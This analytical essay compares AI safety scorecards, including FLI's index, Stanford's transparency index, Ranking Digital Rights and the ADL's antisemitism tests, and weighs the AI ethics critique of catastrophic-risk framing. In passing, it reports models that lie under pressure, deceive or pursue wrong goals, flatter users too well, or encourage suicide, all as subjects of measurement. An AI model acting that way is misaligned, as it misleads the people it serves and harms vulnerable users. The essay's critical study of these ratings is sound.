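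Averaging can hide even this small part. In the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, Google DeepMind's model has a score of 0.00 on BBQ, the discrimination test, but a HELM Safety average of 0.87. That figure is the average of its other four scores, and including BBQ would lower it to 0.70. The averages for xAI and Mistral do include BBQ. The zero is probably a technical failure, since BBQ requires an exact match and a model that answers in the wrong format may get no credit. Still, someone who read only the average would not know that it omitted BBQ.

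On TrustLLM, fairness was the lowest of the six scores for seven of the eight companies with results, and no company scored above 0.43 out of 1 on fairness. The fairness tests may be harder than the others. But FLI's written findings on current harms cover sexual images, suicides and military work without mentioning fairness.

These benchmarks also test only how a model responds to set questions. A company could do well on them without checking what happens when its customers use the model to screen job applicants or tenants, and none of the 37 indicators covers that.

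Privacy has its own indicator, but it partly conflicts with another one in the same domain. FLI gives a company credit for privacy if users can download its best model and run it on their own machines, where the company can't see their data. Under the indicator on fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour), FLI counts the same release as a danger, because malicious users could strip out the safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all release their leading models this way. FLI leaves reviewers to decide whether such a release makes a company safer or less safe.

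### Four editions of Current Harms

FLI has changed its list of indicators in every edition. In the first, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), seven experts assessed six companies on 42 indicators, more than in any later edition. According to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, the assessment included carbon emissions from AI infrastructure. No later edition has an indicator on carbon emissions or on how companies collect training data from the web.

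The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cut the list to 33 indicators in July 2025. It said it had looked for indicators that revealed real differences between companies and had enough public evidence. Carbon emissions may have failed one of those tests, so their absence doesn't prove that FLI thinks pollution is unimportant.

The July 2025 edition had eight indicators of current harms. Three were the general benchmarks HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. Two measured how well models withstood deliberate attacks, using results from a Gray Swan competition and from Cisco. The rest covered fine-tuning, watermarking and privacy.

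In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped the Gray Swan and Cisco results and added benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which left seven indicators. The new benchmarks include tests of whether a model lies under pressure and whether it refuses dangerous expert-level questions about viruses. The virus questions concern a possible future catastrophe more than a current harm.

Neither 2025 edition had an indicator for harm that people had already suffered. Reviewers may have considered such harm anyway. OpenAI's grade for the domain fell from B in July 2025 to C- in December, and FLI advised it to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". But the benchmarks and the panel had also changed, so it's hard to say how much of the fall came from the lawsuits.

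In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, which brought the domain to nine indicators. The evidence on incidents includes lawsuits over suicides and a jury's finding that Meta had endangered children and misled consumers, which led to $375 million in penalties. It also includes a DeepSeek database with more than a million records left open to the internet, and hackers' theft of source code from Mistral. Mistral was mainly the victim, so the theft reflects its security more than any harm its AI did. None of the incidents concerns discrimination.

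Military use falls under both the broad and the catastrophic conceptions of safety. FLI justifies the indicator by citing the risk of deaths now, and also the risks of escalation and of people losing meaningful control over the use of force. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all do defence work, and Mistral gets 10–15% of its revenue from it, but reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They were responding partly to reports that the US military may have used Claude in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed between 175 and 180 people. Anthropic, which has neither confirmed nor denied this, still got the best grade in the domain.

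The current harms domain is a sixth of the grade however many indicators it contains, so adding the two indicators didn't make current harms count for more. It lowered the nominal weight of each existing indicator in the domain from 2.4% to 1.9%.

### Harms that FLI says it misses

The Future of Life Institute admits that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm". Its examples of harms that benchmarks don't capture are psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, wrongful deaths, users' loss of independent thinking, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental damage. Discrimination and labour abuses aren't among them. Many of the harms it lists are hard to measure or to trace to one company. A reviewer called this domain of the index "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and FLI intends to broaden it.

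In another complaint, under risk assessment, one reviewer objected to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and to the lack of any discussion of how companies choose which risks to test for, and called the usual focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The complaint was about the companies, but it applies to FLI too. Its indicator on dangerous capabilities prioritizes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, and AI that deceives people or pursues the wrong goals, so a company could do well on it without testing whether its chatbot encourages suicide.

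FLI justifies this focus by arguing that market forces are often enough to handle more routine risks, while rare and severe ones need deliberate foresight. Many defenders of the catastrophic conception would agree. But FLI's own evidence on current harms makes the claim about markets hard to accept, since companies with hundreds of millions of customers appear in it repeatedly, and competition didn't stop xAI from releasing an image generator that digitally undressed people.

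At least one reviewer did connect present and future harms, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, by treating present harms as evidence about how companies should prepare for much more powerful systems. Under existential safety, this reviewer argued that aligning models with what people want is inadequate as the main safety strategy, because the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably come from models that please or obey their users too well.

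### What FLI states and what it does

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states a broad conception of safety for its index. In 2025 it described the index as an assessment of how companies manage "both immediate harms and catastrophic risks", and the 2026 edition is meant to show how responsibly they develop and deploy advanced systems. FLI's stated mission of reducing large-scale risks is narrower.

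The Index gives most weight to catastrophic risk. Risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety are mostly about such risk and make up half the grade. At least three information-sharing indicators add another 5%, including one on whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Current harms get less than 17%, and some of that goes to tests such as the one about viruses. The remaining indicators, on subjects such as whistleblowing, could apply to either catastrophic risk or current harms.

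FLI also relies on two outside sources that rate companies only on catastrophic risk. It takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and much of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch. FLI also says it highlights companies' strategies for existential risk because planning ahead for that risk has become urgent. That priority is reasonable, but it means the overall grade shouldn't be treated as a balanced measure of present harms and catastrophic risk.

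However, both indicators that FLI added in 2026 concern current harms, and reviewers failed xAI in that domain despite its respectable benchmark scores. A rater concerned only with catastrophic risk would have had little reason to do either. In practice, FLI therefore uses a mixed conception of safety that gives catastrophic risk roughly three times the weight of present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't rule out this ratio, since catastrophic risk might deserve even more weight. But FLI hasn't argued for the ratio, which results from counting its six domains equally.

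## Ratings of present harms, rights and disclosure

FLI gives current harms a sixth of its grade. Other raters base their ratings on those harms, or on the rights and information people need to address them.

### Why start with harms that already exist?

Raters can observe present harms, whereas to rate readiness for a catastrophe they have to judge how companies would handle an event that has never happened. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, held more than 25,000 conversations with six AI models in 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that some models wrote video scripts blaming economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks". Readers can check this by trying similar prompts, though the models may have changed since.

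Present harms also have identifiable victims, and companies already owe many of them legal duties. Book authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, and Wan and colleagues put the settlement at $1.5 billion. A rater who marks a company down for breaking copyright or privacy law is applying a standard that legislatures and courts set, so the company can't easily dismiss it as the rater's opinion. This argument is weaker for legal harms. Most antisemitic speech is lawful in the United States, so the ADL has to defend its standard on other grounds.

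Raters of present harms also argue for acting early. Daniel Kelley of the ADL told JNS, a Jewish news service, that technology companies started investing in addressing antisemitism on social media only when it was too late to prevent it. The ADL hopes to catch the same problem sooner in chatbots. Its argument resembles the case for preparing early for catastrophes, except that the ADL can point to a previous technology where delay did damage.

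Finally, a rater of present harms could in principle check scores against outcomes, which nobody could do for a rating of extinction risk. For example, if companies with good privacy scores leaked as much data as the rest, something would be wrong with the scores.

The check is also hard to run in practice for present harms. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that reports of AI incidents are increasing, but that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness or privacy over time. Incident reports are a poor substitute because they depend on what people notice and choose to record. They may also not be independent of the ratings. The OECD's incident monitor logged the ADL's own findings as an AI incident, under the title *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), so testing the ADL's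 scores against that database would partly mean comparing them with the ADL's own findings.

### How the Transparency Index works

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index mostly leaves the judging of harms to others. Wan and colleagues score whether companies publish the facts that others would need. They use 100 indicators in three domains:

- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what goes into a model, including data, labour, computing power and energy.
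- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model's properties, abilities and risks, and how the company releases it.
- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers who uses the model, what effects it has and what rules the company sets for its use.

A company gets either one point or none for each indicator. Equal weights still reflect priorities, because a subject with more indicators counts for more. Twenty indicators concern training data and only five concern risks. Disclosing how much water a company used to train its model counts as much as testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results. Wan and colleagues chose the indicators to cover the whole AI supply chain, which isn't the same as ranking harms by severity.

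In spring 2025 the Stanford team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, a smaller share than the year before. The team wrote reports on six more companies from public documents, with help from an AI agent built on Claude. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people checked everything it found.

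Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond, which often led to long exchanges by email and video call. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

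The score therefore partly measures how much work a company puts into answering, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the Stanford team wrote. Some of that gap probably reflects which companies were willing to take part. But companies also published new information in their reports, which the index is partly meant to encourage.

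### What IBM disclosed

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* covers the top-scoring company and prints the rule for each indicator beside IBM's answer and the reason for the score.

**Data acquisition.** A company has to name its five largest sources of each kind of training data. If it crawls the web, it also has to name its crawler and explain how site owners can opt out. IBM named its crawler and the four organisations it licenses data from. None of the other 12 companies disclosed their licensed sources. On average, companies earned 31% of the points for data acquisition.

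**Data labour.** To earn this point, a company has to say what it pays the people who produce its data, which countries they mainly live in and what protections they have. The sample answer describes a contractor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month. IBM earned the point by saying that it had acquired no new data made by people. It licenses data from Scale, which is known for hiring people to label data, but what Scale pays them did not affect IBM's score.

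**Energy use.** Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). IBM estimated that training its Granite 3.0 8B model took 757 megawatt-hours, multiplying 832,102 hours of chip time by 700 watts per chip and then by 1.3 for the data centre's overheads. From this it estimated that training emitted 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide and used 2.1 million litres of water.

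IBM also reported training the model on 768 chips over 120 days. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have used about 2.2 million hours, more than two and a half times the number of hours used in the energy estimate. There may be a simple explanation, such as long pauses in training. But the scorers awarded all the points without commenting on the difference, so a point is not confirmation that an answer is accurate.

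Twelve indicators cover how people use a model after its release and what effects it has. IBM earned ten of these points, but six of them were for saying that it didn't have the information or couldn't share it. IBM says it has no access to data on how outside customers use Granite. That may be good for their privacy, but it means the company with the best score in the index's history could say little about its model's use and effects. None of the 13 companies published detailed figures on how much people use their flagship model.

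### Points for admitting to a bad practice

A company can also earn points by disclosing its shortcomings. It gets one point for stating that it has no policy protecting good-faith researchers from legal action, and another for stating that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated. A company with no bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) can get a point by saying so. Anthropic has a bug bounty but didn't get the point because it left out key terms when describing it.

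Some indicators require a company to do more than disclose information. A company earns the point for open weights only if it lets people download its model, although FLI treats the same decision as a possible danger. But most of the index can't distinguish a company that treats people well from one that openly reports treating them badly.

Wan and colleagues would not see this as a mistake, because they value transparency as a means to other goals and expect journalists, customers, investors and lawmakers to use what companies disclose. If a company admits that it offers researchers no legal protection, campaigners at least know what to ask for. This division of labour is reasonable as long as nobody treats IBM's transparency score of 95 as a measure of safety.

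A harder problem with relying on disclosure is that companies can already be sued over many present harms. Enforceable law is one of the best reasons to rate these harms, but it also gives companies a reason to hide the evidence, which makes some of the harms harder to rate. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could increase a company's liability. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points.

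The EU's AI Act may improve disclosure, since it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues aligned their indicators with the official template for that summary. They expect this to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards, but that edition doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

### Did transparency really fall by 17 points?

These are the scores from the 2025 edition:

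| Company | Score out of 100 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, and much of that fall came from a change in which companies the Stanford team scored. Five companies from 2024 dropped out, and the four new ones averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points.

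Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept nine of them, adapted others to make 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for a clear but incomplete description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Other rules became more lenient. For example, a company can now often get a point for explaining that a supplier holds the missing information.

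Some companies did start disclosing less. OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the energy it used, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point fall in the average.

The three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more detail because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Ordinary users can do less with this detail and have less power to demand it. This is a good argument for a public rating, since the companies whose chatbots reach the most people have less commercial reason to be open.

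### Ratings based on rights, children and hate speech

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) also rates companies, but against international human rights standards. Its 2025 edition covered 14 big technology firms. RDR's *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) put Microsoft first with 50%, and no company has scored above 50% in the last three editions. Alphabet got 49% and Meta 47%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. RDR also found that companies were training AI models on the data of billions of users who had no way to opt out.

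Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) kept the indicators from its previous edition, so its trends are easier to trust than Stanford's. Its *Score changes since 2022* (2025) reports that 10 of the 13 companies RDR had scored before improved, while X, Apple and the Russian company VK declined. X fell from first place to seventh, the largest drop in the index's history. But RDR, too, relies on what companies publish. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the most progress, but RDR said it was unclear how their new policies worked in practice. All three still said nothing about government demands for user data.

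The ADL rates products. Its researchers tested models on 37 subjects in five kinds of interaction, including survey questions, longer conversations and requests to summarise a document. People and AI systems assessed the answers. Swindle reports in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* that Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Models did best on survey questions and worst on summaries. When asked to summarise hateful documents, some supplied supporting arguments with no warning or counterargument.

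That finding is useful because a survey question is fairly obviously a test, whereas people ask for summaries every day. It is also the kind of problem that a product rating can reveal and a review of company policy would probably miss. However, the ADL's scores don't show why Grok did badly, or whether anyone at xAI is responsible for fixing it.

Common Sense Media rates products as well. Its warning labels help parents decide whether a child should use a product. They are less useful for comparing companies, since one company can sell both a risky companion app and a harmless homework tool.

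| Rater | Rates | Main concern | Basis for the scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CRFM | Companies | Disclosure | 100 yes-or-no indicators | IBM first, 95 out of 100 |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Companies | Privacy, expression, governance | More than 300 aspects of policy | Microsoft first, 50% |
| ADL | Products | Antisemitism, extremism | More than 25,000 test conversations | Claude first, 80 out of 100 |
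| Common Sense Media | Products | Risk to children | Risk labels | ChatGPT "High Risk" |

The World Benchmarking Alliance, which used to run RDR, promotes ethical AI more directly. Its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes how it coordinates investors and civil society groups that press technology companies for better policies and disclosures. The Alliance is therefore a rater that may also use ratings like these.

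### Which present harms?

Each rater of present harms covers only some of them. xAI's Grok came last in the ADL's test but close to the top of a privacy ranking by Incogni, a company that removes people's personal data from the internet for a fee. Mistral's chatbot came first in the same ranking, according to Digital Watch's *Le Chat leads AI privacy ranking report*, although Mistral scored only 18 for transparency. These results don't contradict each other, since a chatbot can, for example, collect little data about its users and still make false claims about Jews.

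A rater's definition of a single harm can also include a disputed value judgment. One of the ADL's three subject areas is anti-Zionist bias, which it classes as a form of antisemitism. Many people would agree that a conspiracy theory about Zionists is antisemitic, but they disagree about where political criticism of Zionism becomes hatred of Jews. A rater who drew that line elsewhere might mark some of the same answers differently, so observing an answer doesn't settle whether it is harmful.

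Reducing one harm can also increase another. Stanford HAI's 2026 report cites research in which making a model more private made it less fair. If a rater measured only one of the two, that choice would determine whether it rewarded or penalised the change.

RDR answers the charge that its values are arbitrary by saying that it didn't invent its standards. It contrasts international human rights with what it calls "a universe of shapeshifting ethical frameworks". This is a strong answer, but human rights also cover discrimination and working conditions, and RDR has concentrated on privacy and expression. It seems to recognise the gap. Its planned scorecard for generative AI would add non-discrimination, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Generative AI Accountability Indicators (GAIA)* (2025), and in 2026 RDR promised investigations beyond its traditional focus.

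The ADL replies that specialists should test what they know. Oren Segal, who leads its work against extremism, said the index fills a gap in AI safety research by applying expertise in the field. He was using "safety" in the broad sense, and in that sense he is right that this work belongs in AI safety research. Several narrow ratings, each by people who understand one harm well, might serve the public better than one broad rating by generalists. But harms that no well-funded organisation works on may go unrated.

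### Harms that have not happened yet

Ratings of present harms provide little information about dangers that nobody has seen. The ADL deliberately tested how ordinary users interact with chatbots, so its scores don't measure how much help a determined terrorist could get. RDR reads policies that mostly concern the users of existing services. If a company built a far more dangerous model and used it only internally, neither rating would be likely to reflect it.

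Despite its emphasis on data and energy, the Transparency Index also has indicators on protecting models from theft, outside testing before release, and the level of risk a company considers unacceptable. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed their security measures against theft, and seven disclosed risk thresholds. But a company gets the same point however high it sets its threshold, so readers have to look up the threshold and decide whether it is sensible.

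The scores give only mixed support to one defence of these ratings, that current conduct is the best available evidence of future conduct. The defence is plausible, since a company that won't say how it treats data workers may be no more forthcoming about a dangerous experiment. xAI came joint last for transparency and also failed FLI's assessment, but Anthropic, which FLI ranked first, earned fewer than half of Stanford's points. Anthropic told the Stanford team that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, yet it published risk evaluations and evidence on how well its safeguards worked. Companies seem to be open about some subjects and secretive about others, so a good record on privacy or labour is weak evidence about how a company would handle a catastrophic risk.

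## The objection from AI ethics researchers

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2023). The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the environmental impact and biases of large language models. The four objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They attribute the harms of AI to the people and corporations who deploy it, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

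Critics in AI ethics make three claims that are easy to run together:

- Attention to existential risk distracts from present harms.
- The catastrophic conception of safety brings a particular philosophy into what looks like neutral assessment.
- Companies can use the catastrophic conception to define safety so that nobody examines their current conduct.

Each could be true without the others. A rating might rest on a debatable philosophy, for instance, without drawing anyone's attention away from discrimination.

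The critics were writing about the AI debate as a whole, not about scorecards. The Stochastic Parrots reply and Lazar and Nelson's editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, both date from 2023. Two longer studies came out in spring 2024: the paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues. FLI and SaferAI released their first ratings later that year. Only *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, appeared after that, and it names FLI as an influential organisation but doesn't discuss its grades. All these arguments therefore need adapting before they count against a rating, and some are easier to adapt than others.

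### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Bender and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors listed specific harms, quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*: worker exploitation and "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes the information supply, and power concentrated in a few hands. Bender and Alex Hanna later made a similar case in Scientific American, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

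FLI denied that it was ignoring such harms and pointed reporters to a page that acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, effects on workers and environmental damage, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But an organisation can acknowledge a harm and still draw attention away from it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the distraction argument as the claim that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely disasters is lost to people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups.

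The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that causal claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Everyone then rated how worried they were about various risks.

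People were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about discrimination.

The survey can't show much about funding, because people can become more worried about one thing without becoming less worried about another, whereas a foundation that spends a million dollars on one project can't spend it on a second. A few headlines in a survey also influence people much less than years of news coverage.

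The evidence on legislation is mixed. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The order still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) The AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that other international bodies and national governments were already working on present harms. That division of work is reasonable if the others do their part.

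Funding is even harder to interpret. In August 2023, after the spring's wave of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in its previous grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This shows that catastrophic risk attracts a lot of money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to fairness research. Nobody knows what the Ford Foundation would have given without the extinction debate.

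The companies' own budgets are a more promising place to look for a trade-off. Lazar and Nelson point out that big AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The same employer was paying for both kinds of work, but technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time and might have cut those teams anyway.

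None of this evidence concerns ratings, where arithmetic settles part of the question. The weights in an overall grade add up to 100%, so giving more weight to catastrophic risk leaves less for everything else. If FLI added a seventh domain about loss of control and kept its method of averaging, the weight of its Current Harms domain would fall from 16.7% to 14.3%, regardless of how worried the public was about discrimination.

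FLI has recently given current harms more attention, at least in what it asks, by adding indicators for them. Other organisations rate companies on disclosure and digital rights, so people who care about those can consult their ratings. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test whether ratings of catastrophic risk get more notice and so crowd out the others in practice. A researcher could show people FLI's overall grades with and without the column for current harms, and ask which company they would trust with their data.

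### Is longtermism built into the grades?

Loi and colleagues define longtermism as the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. They describe effective altruism as an approach to doing good that relies on evidence and tends to favour impartial calculation. They accept that future people matter and say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to the mathematics that often goes with these views.

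AI ethics researchers worry that counting future lives favours work on extinction almost regardless of how small the chance of extinction is. If ten trillion people could live in the future, cutting that chance by one in a million would count as saving ten million lives on average, and few projects that help people now could match that.

Loi and colleagues have several objections to this. The probabilities come from asking experts about something that has never happened, unlike the frequencies observed by tossing a coin many times. The method also favours dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a grave threat, but longtermists give this route to disaster much less attention than misaligned AI. Loi and colleagues admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical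 research. They also object that the calculation gives little weight to dignity or justice, which are hard to express as numbers, even though it seems neutral because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction.

The objection about probabilities applies to SaferAI more than to FLI, because SaferAI wants companies to put a number on the risk they will accept. Such a number would look precise even if it rested on guesses. But SaferAI took the practice from engineering, where people use it without any view about future generations. Having to give a number might at least force a company to state its assumptions.

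Longtermism is harder to find in the ratings. Nobody has to be a longtermist to want a company to prevent a pandemic, or to think that killing the eight billion people now alive would be worse than a biased hiring tool. FLI's weights count against the idea that longtermism determined them, because a rater who strictly followed the longtermist calculation would give present harms almost no weight, and FLI gives them a sixth of the grade. AI Lab Watch gives present harms no weight, which a longtermist might well choose, but so might someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone within twenty years.

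The charge of false neutrality also depends on how a rater describes itself. AI Lab Watch is open about its focus. The charge is stronger against FLI, because a reader who sees a single letter grade for "AI safety" can't tell that roughly half of it is about catastrophic risk.

Gebru and Torres go further than AlgorithmWatch. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements look forward, in various ways, to a future transformed by technology. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They trace the ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and claim that racist and ableist attitudes from that tradition are still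 common in the movement to build AGI.

The history is a weak argument against a rating. Whether an indicator on outside testing is any good doesn't depend on what its inventor's intellectual ancestors believed. Bristow and colleagues report a similar reply from inside and outside the AI safety community, that the label conflates distinct ideas and that preventing AI-driven catastrophes is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. It covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster. Knowing that the label applies to a rater therefore doesn't help predict how that rater will grade.

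Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a system against its intended purpose, and they say nobody can properly do this with AGI because it has no defined purpose. If they are right, a company could get full marks for its tests of dangerous capabilities without having properly tested its system. SaferAI and FLI can answer that a company can test for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, without knowing everything people will use the model for. That seems right, but such tests only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. SaferAI seems to recognise this problem, since it has a criterion on searching for unknown dangers.

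### How a community's ideas reach a scorecard

Ahmed and colleagues study how convictions spread, which may be more useful for judging a rating than the convictions' origins. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share both values and ideas about what counts as knowledge. The ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought it together. Its members spread these ideas through career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. According to a talk abstract from Princeton CITP, the university centre where the research began, this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", and anyone evaluating the claims needs to understand it.

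The ratings show signs of this. FLI draws on both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. According to a Stanford HAI report (2024) on another talk by Shazeda Ahmed, the field also lacks consensus on how to measure progress. If researchers can't agree on whether their own work is succeeding, a rater should be modest about scoring companies on their contribution to it.

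The culture can change, though. In the discussion after that talk, participants noted that rapid progress in AI had led people in the community to focus on risks within the next five to ten years. The study gives a reason to check the community's claims with people outside it, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong, because a belief can spread through forums and prizes and still be true.

The critics hold contestable values too. Bristow and colleagues associate the alignment side with utilitarian values, which seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number. They associate the ethics side with egalitarian values, or with prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to people who are badly off. They also insist that the two camps are partly stereotypes. AlgorithmWatch openly bases its approach on justice and autonomy. Many people share these commitments, but they are no more neutral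 than a concern for future generations.

These values would lead to different formulas. Loi and colleagues hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, but FLI's average allows this. A scorecard based strictly on the rights-based view might cap a company's overall grade after any serious violation. That would please AlgorithmWatch's supporters, but a utilitarian would object that one violation had hidden a great deal of good work. Even Ranking Digital Rights, which starts from human rights, reports a single percentage for each company.

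### Do companies get to define safety?

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bender responded that such talk distracts people from the companies' own practices (Goudarzi, 2023). Gebru and Torres similarly claim that people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability.

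Loi and colleagues explain why a company might prefer to talk about extinction. If advanced AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Warning about superintelligence therefore costs the company nothing in the near term and makes it look responsible, whereas a rule about wages for data workers would cost it money immediately.

The argument that promises about catastrophic risk place no burden on AI developers was stronger when developers only talked about the risk. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 was a considerable near-term setback for the company. And if such promises were no burden, leading developers would have had little reason to weaken their pledges to pause.

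SaferAI's rating is the most vulnerable to this objection because SaferAI assesses only what companies themselves write about catastrophic risk. But SaferAI chose the criteria, and the best company scored 34%. A company trying to deflect criticism would probably not want that score, although it could still advertise coming first.

FLI does examine current conduct, and its reviewers have marked companies down for it. There is also little sign that its best-known donor bought favourable treatment. PC Gamer noted that the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, and FLI has since given Elon Musk's company xAI a failing grade. One case can't rule out subtler influence, but a rater that protected its donors would probably have graded xAI less harshly.

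Lazar and Nelson make a slightly different objection, which is that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate. They argue that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers of advanced systems. This objection applies less to developer scorecards, which already include questions about whistleblowers and boards, than to benchmarks that score a model alone. But the scorecards mostly lack evidence from the people whom AI affects, such as tenants whom a landlord's software has rejected.

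Each side accuses the other of taking over the word "safety". In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Alondra Nelson says that academics and trust and safety teams always used a broad definition in their early work, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow it. The history partly supports her. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) explains that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson had led the work on, drew on conventional safety science and treated discrimination as a matter of safety.

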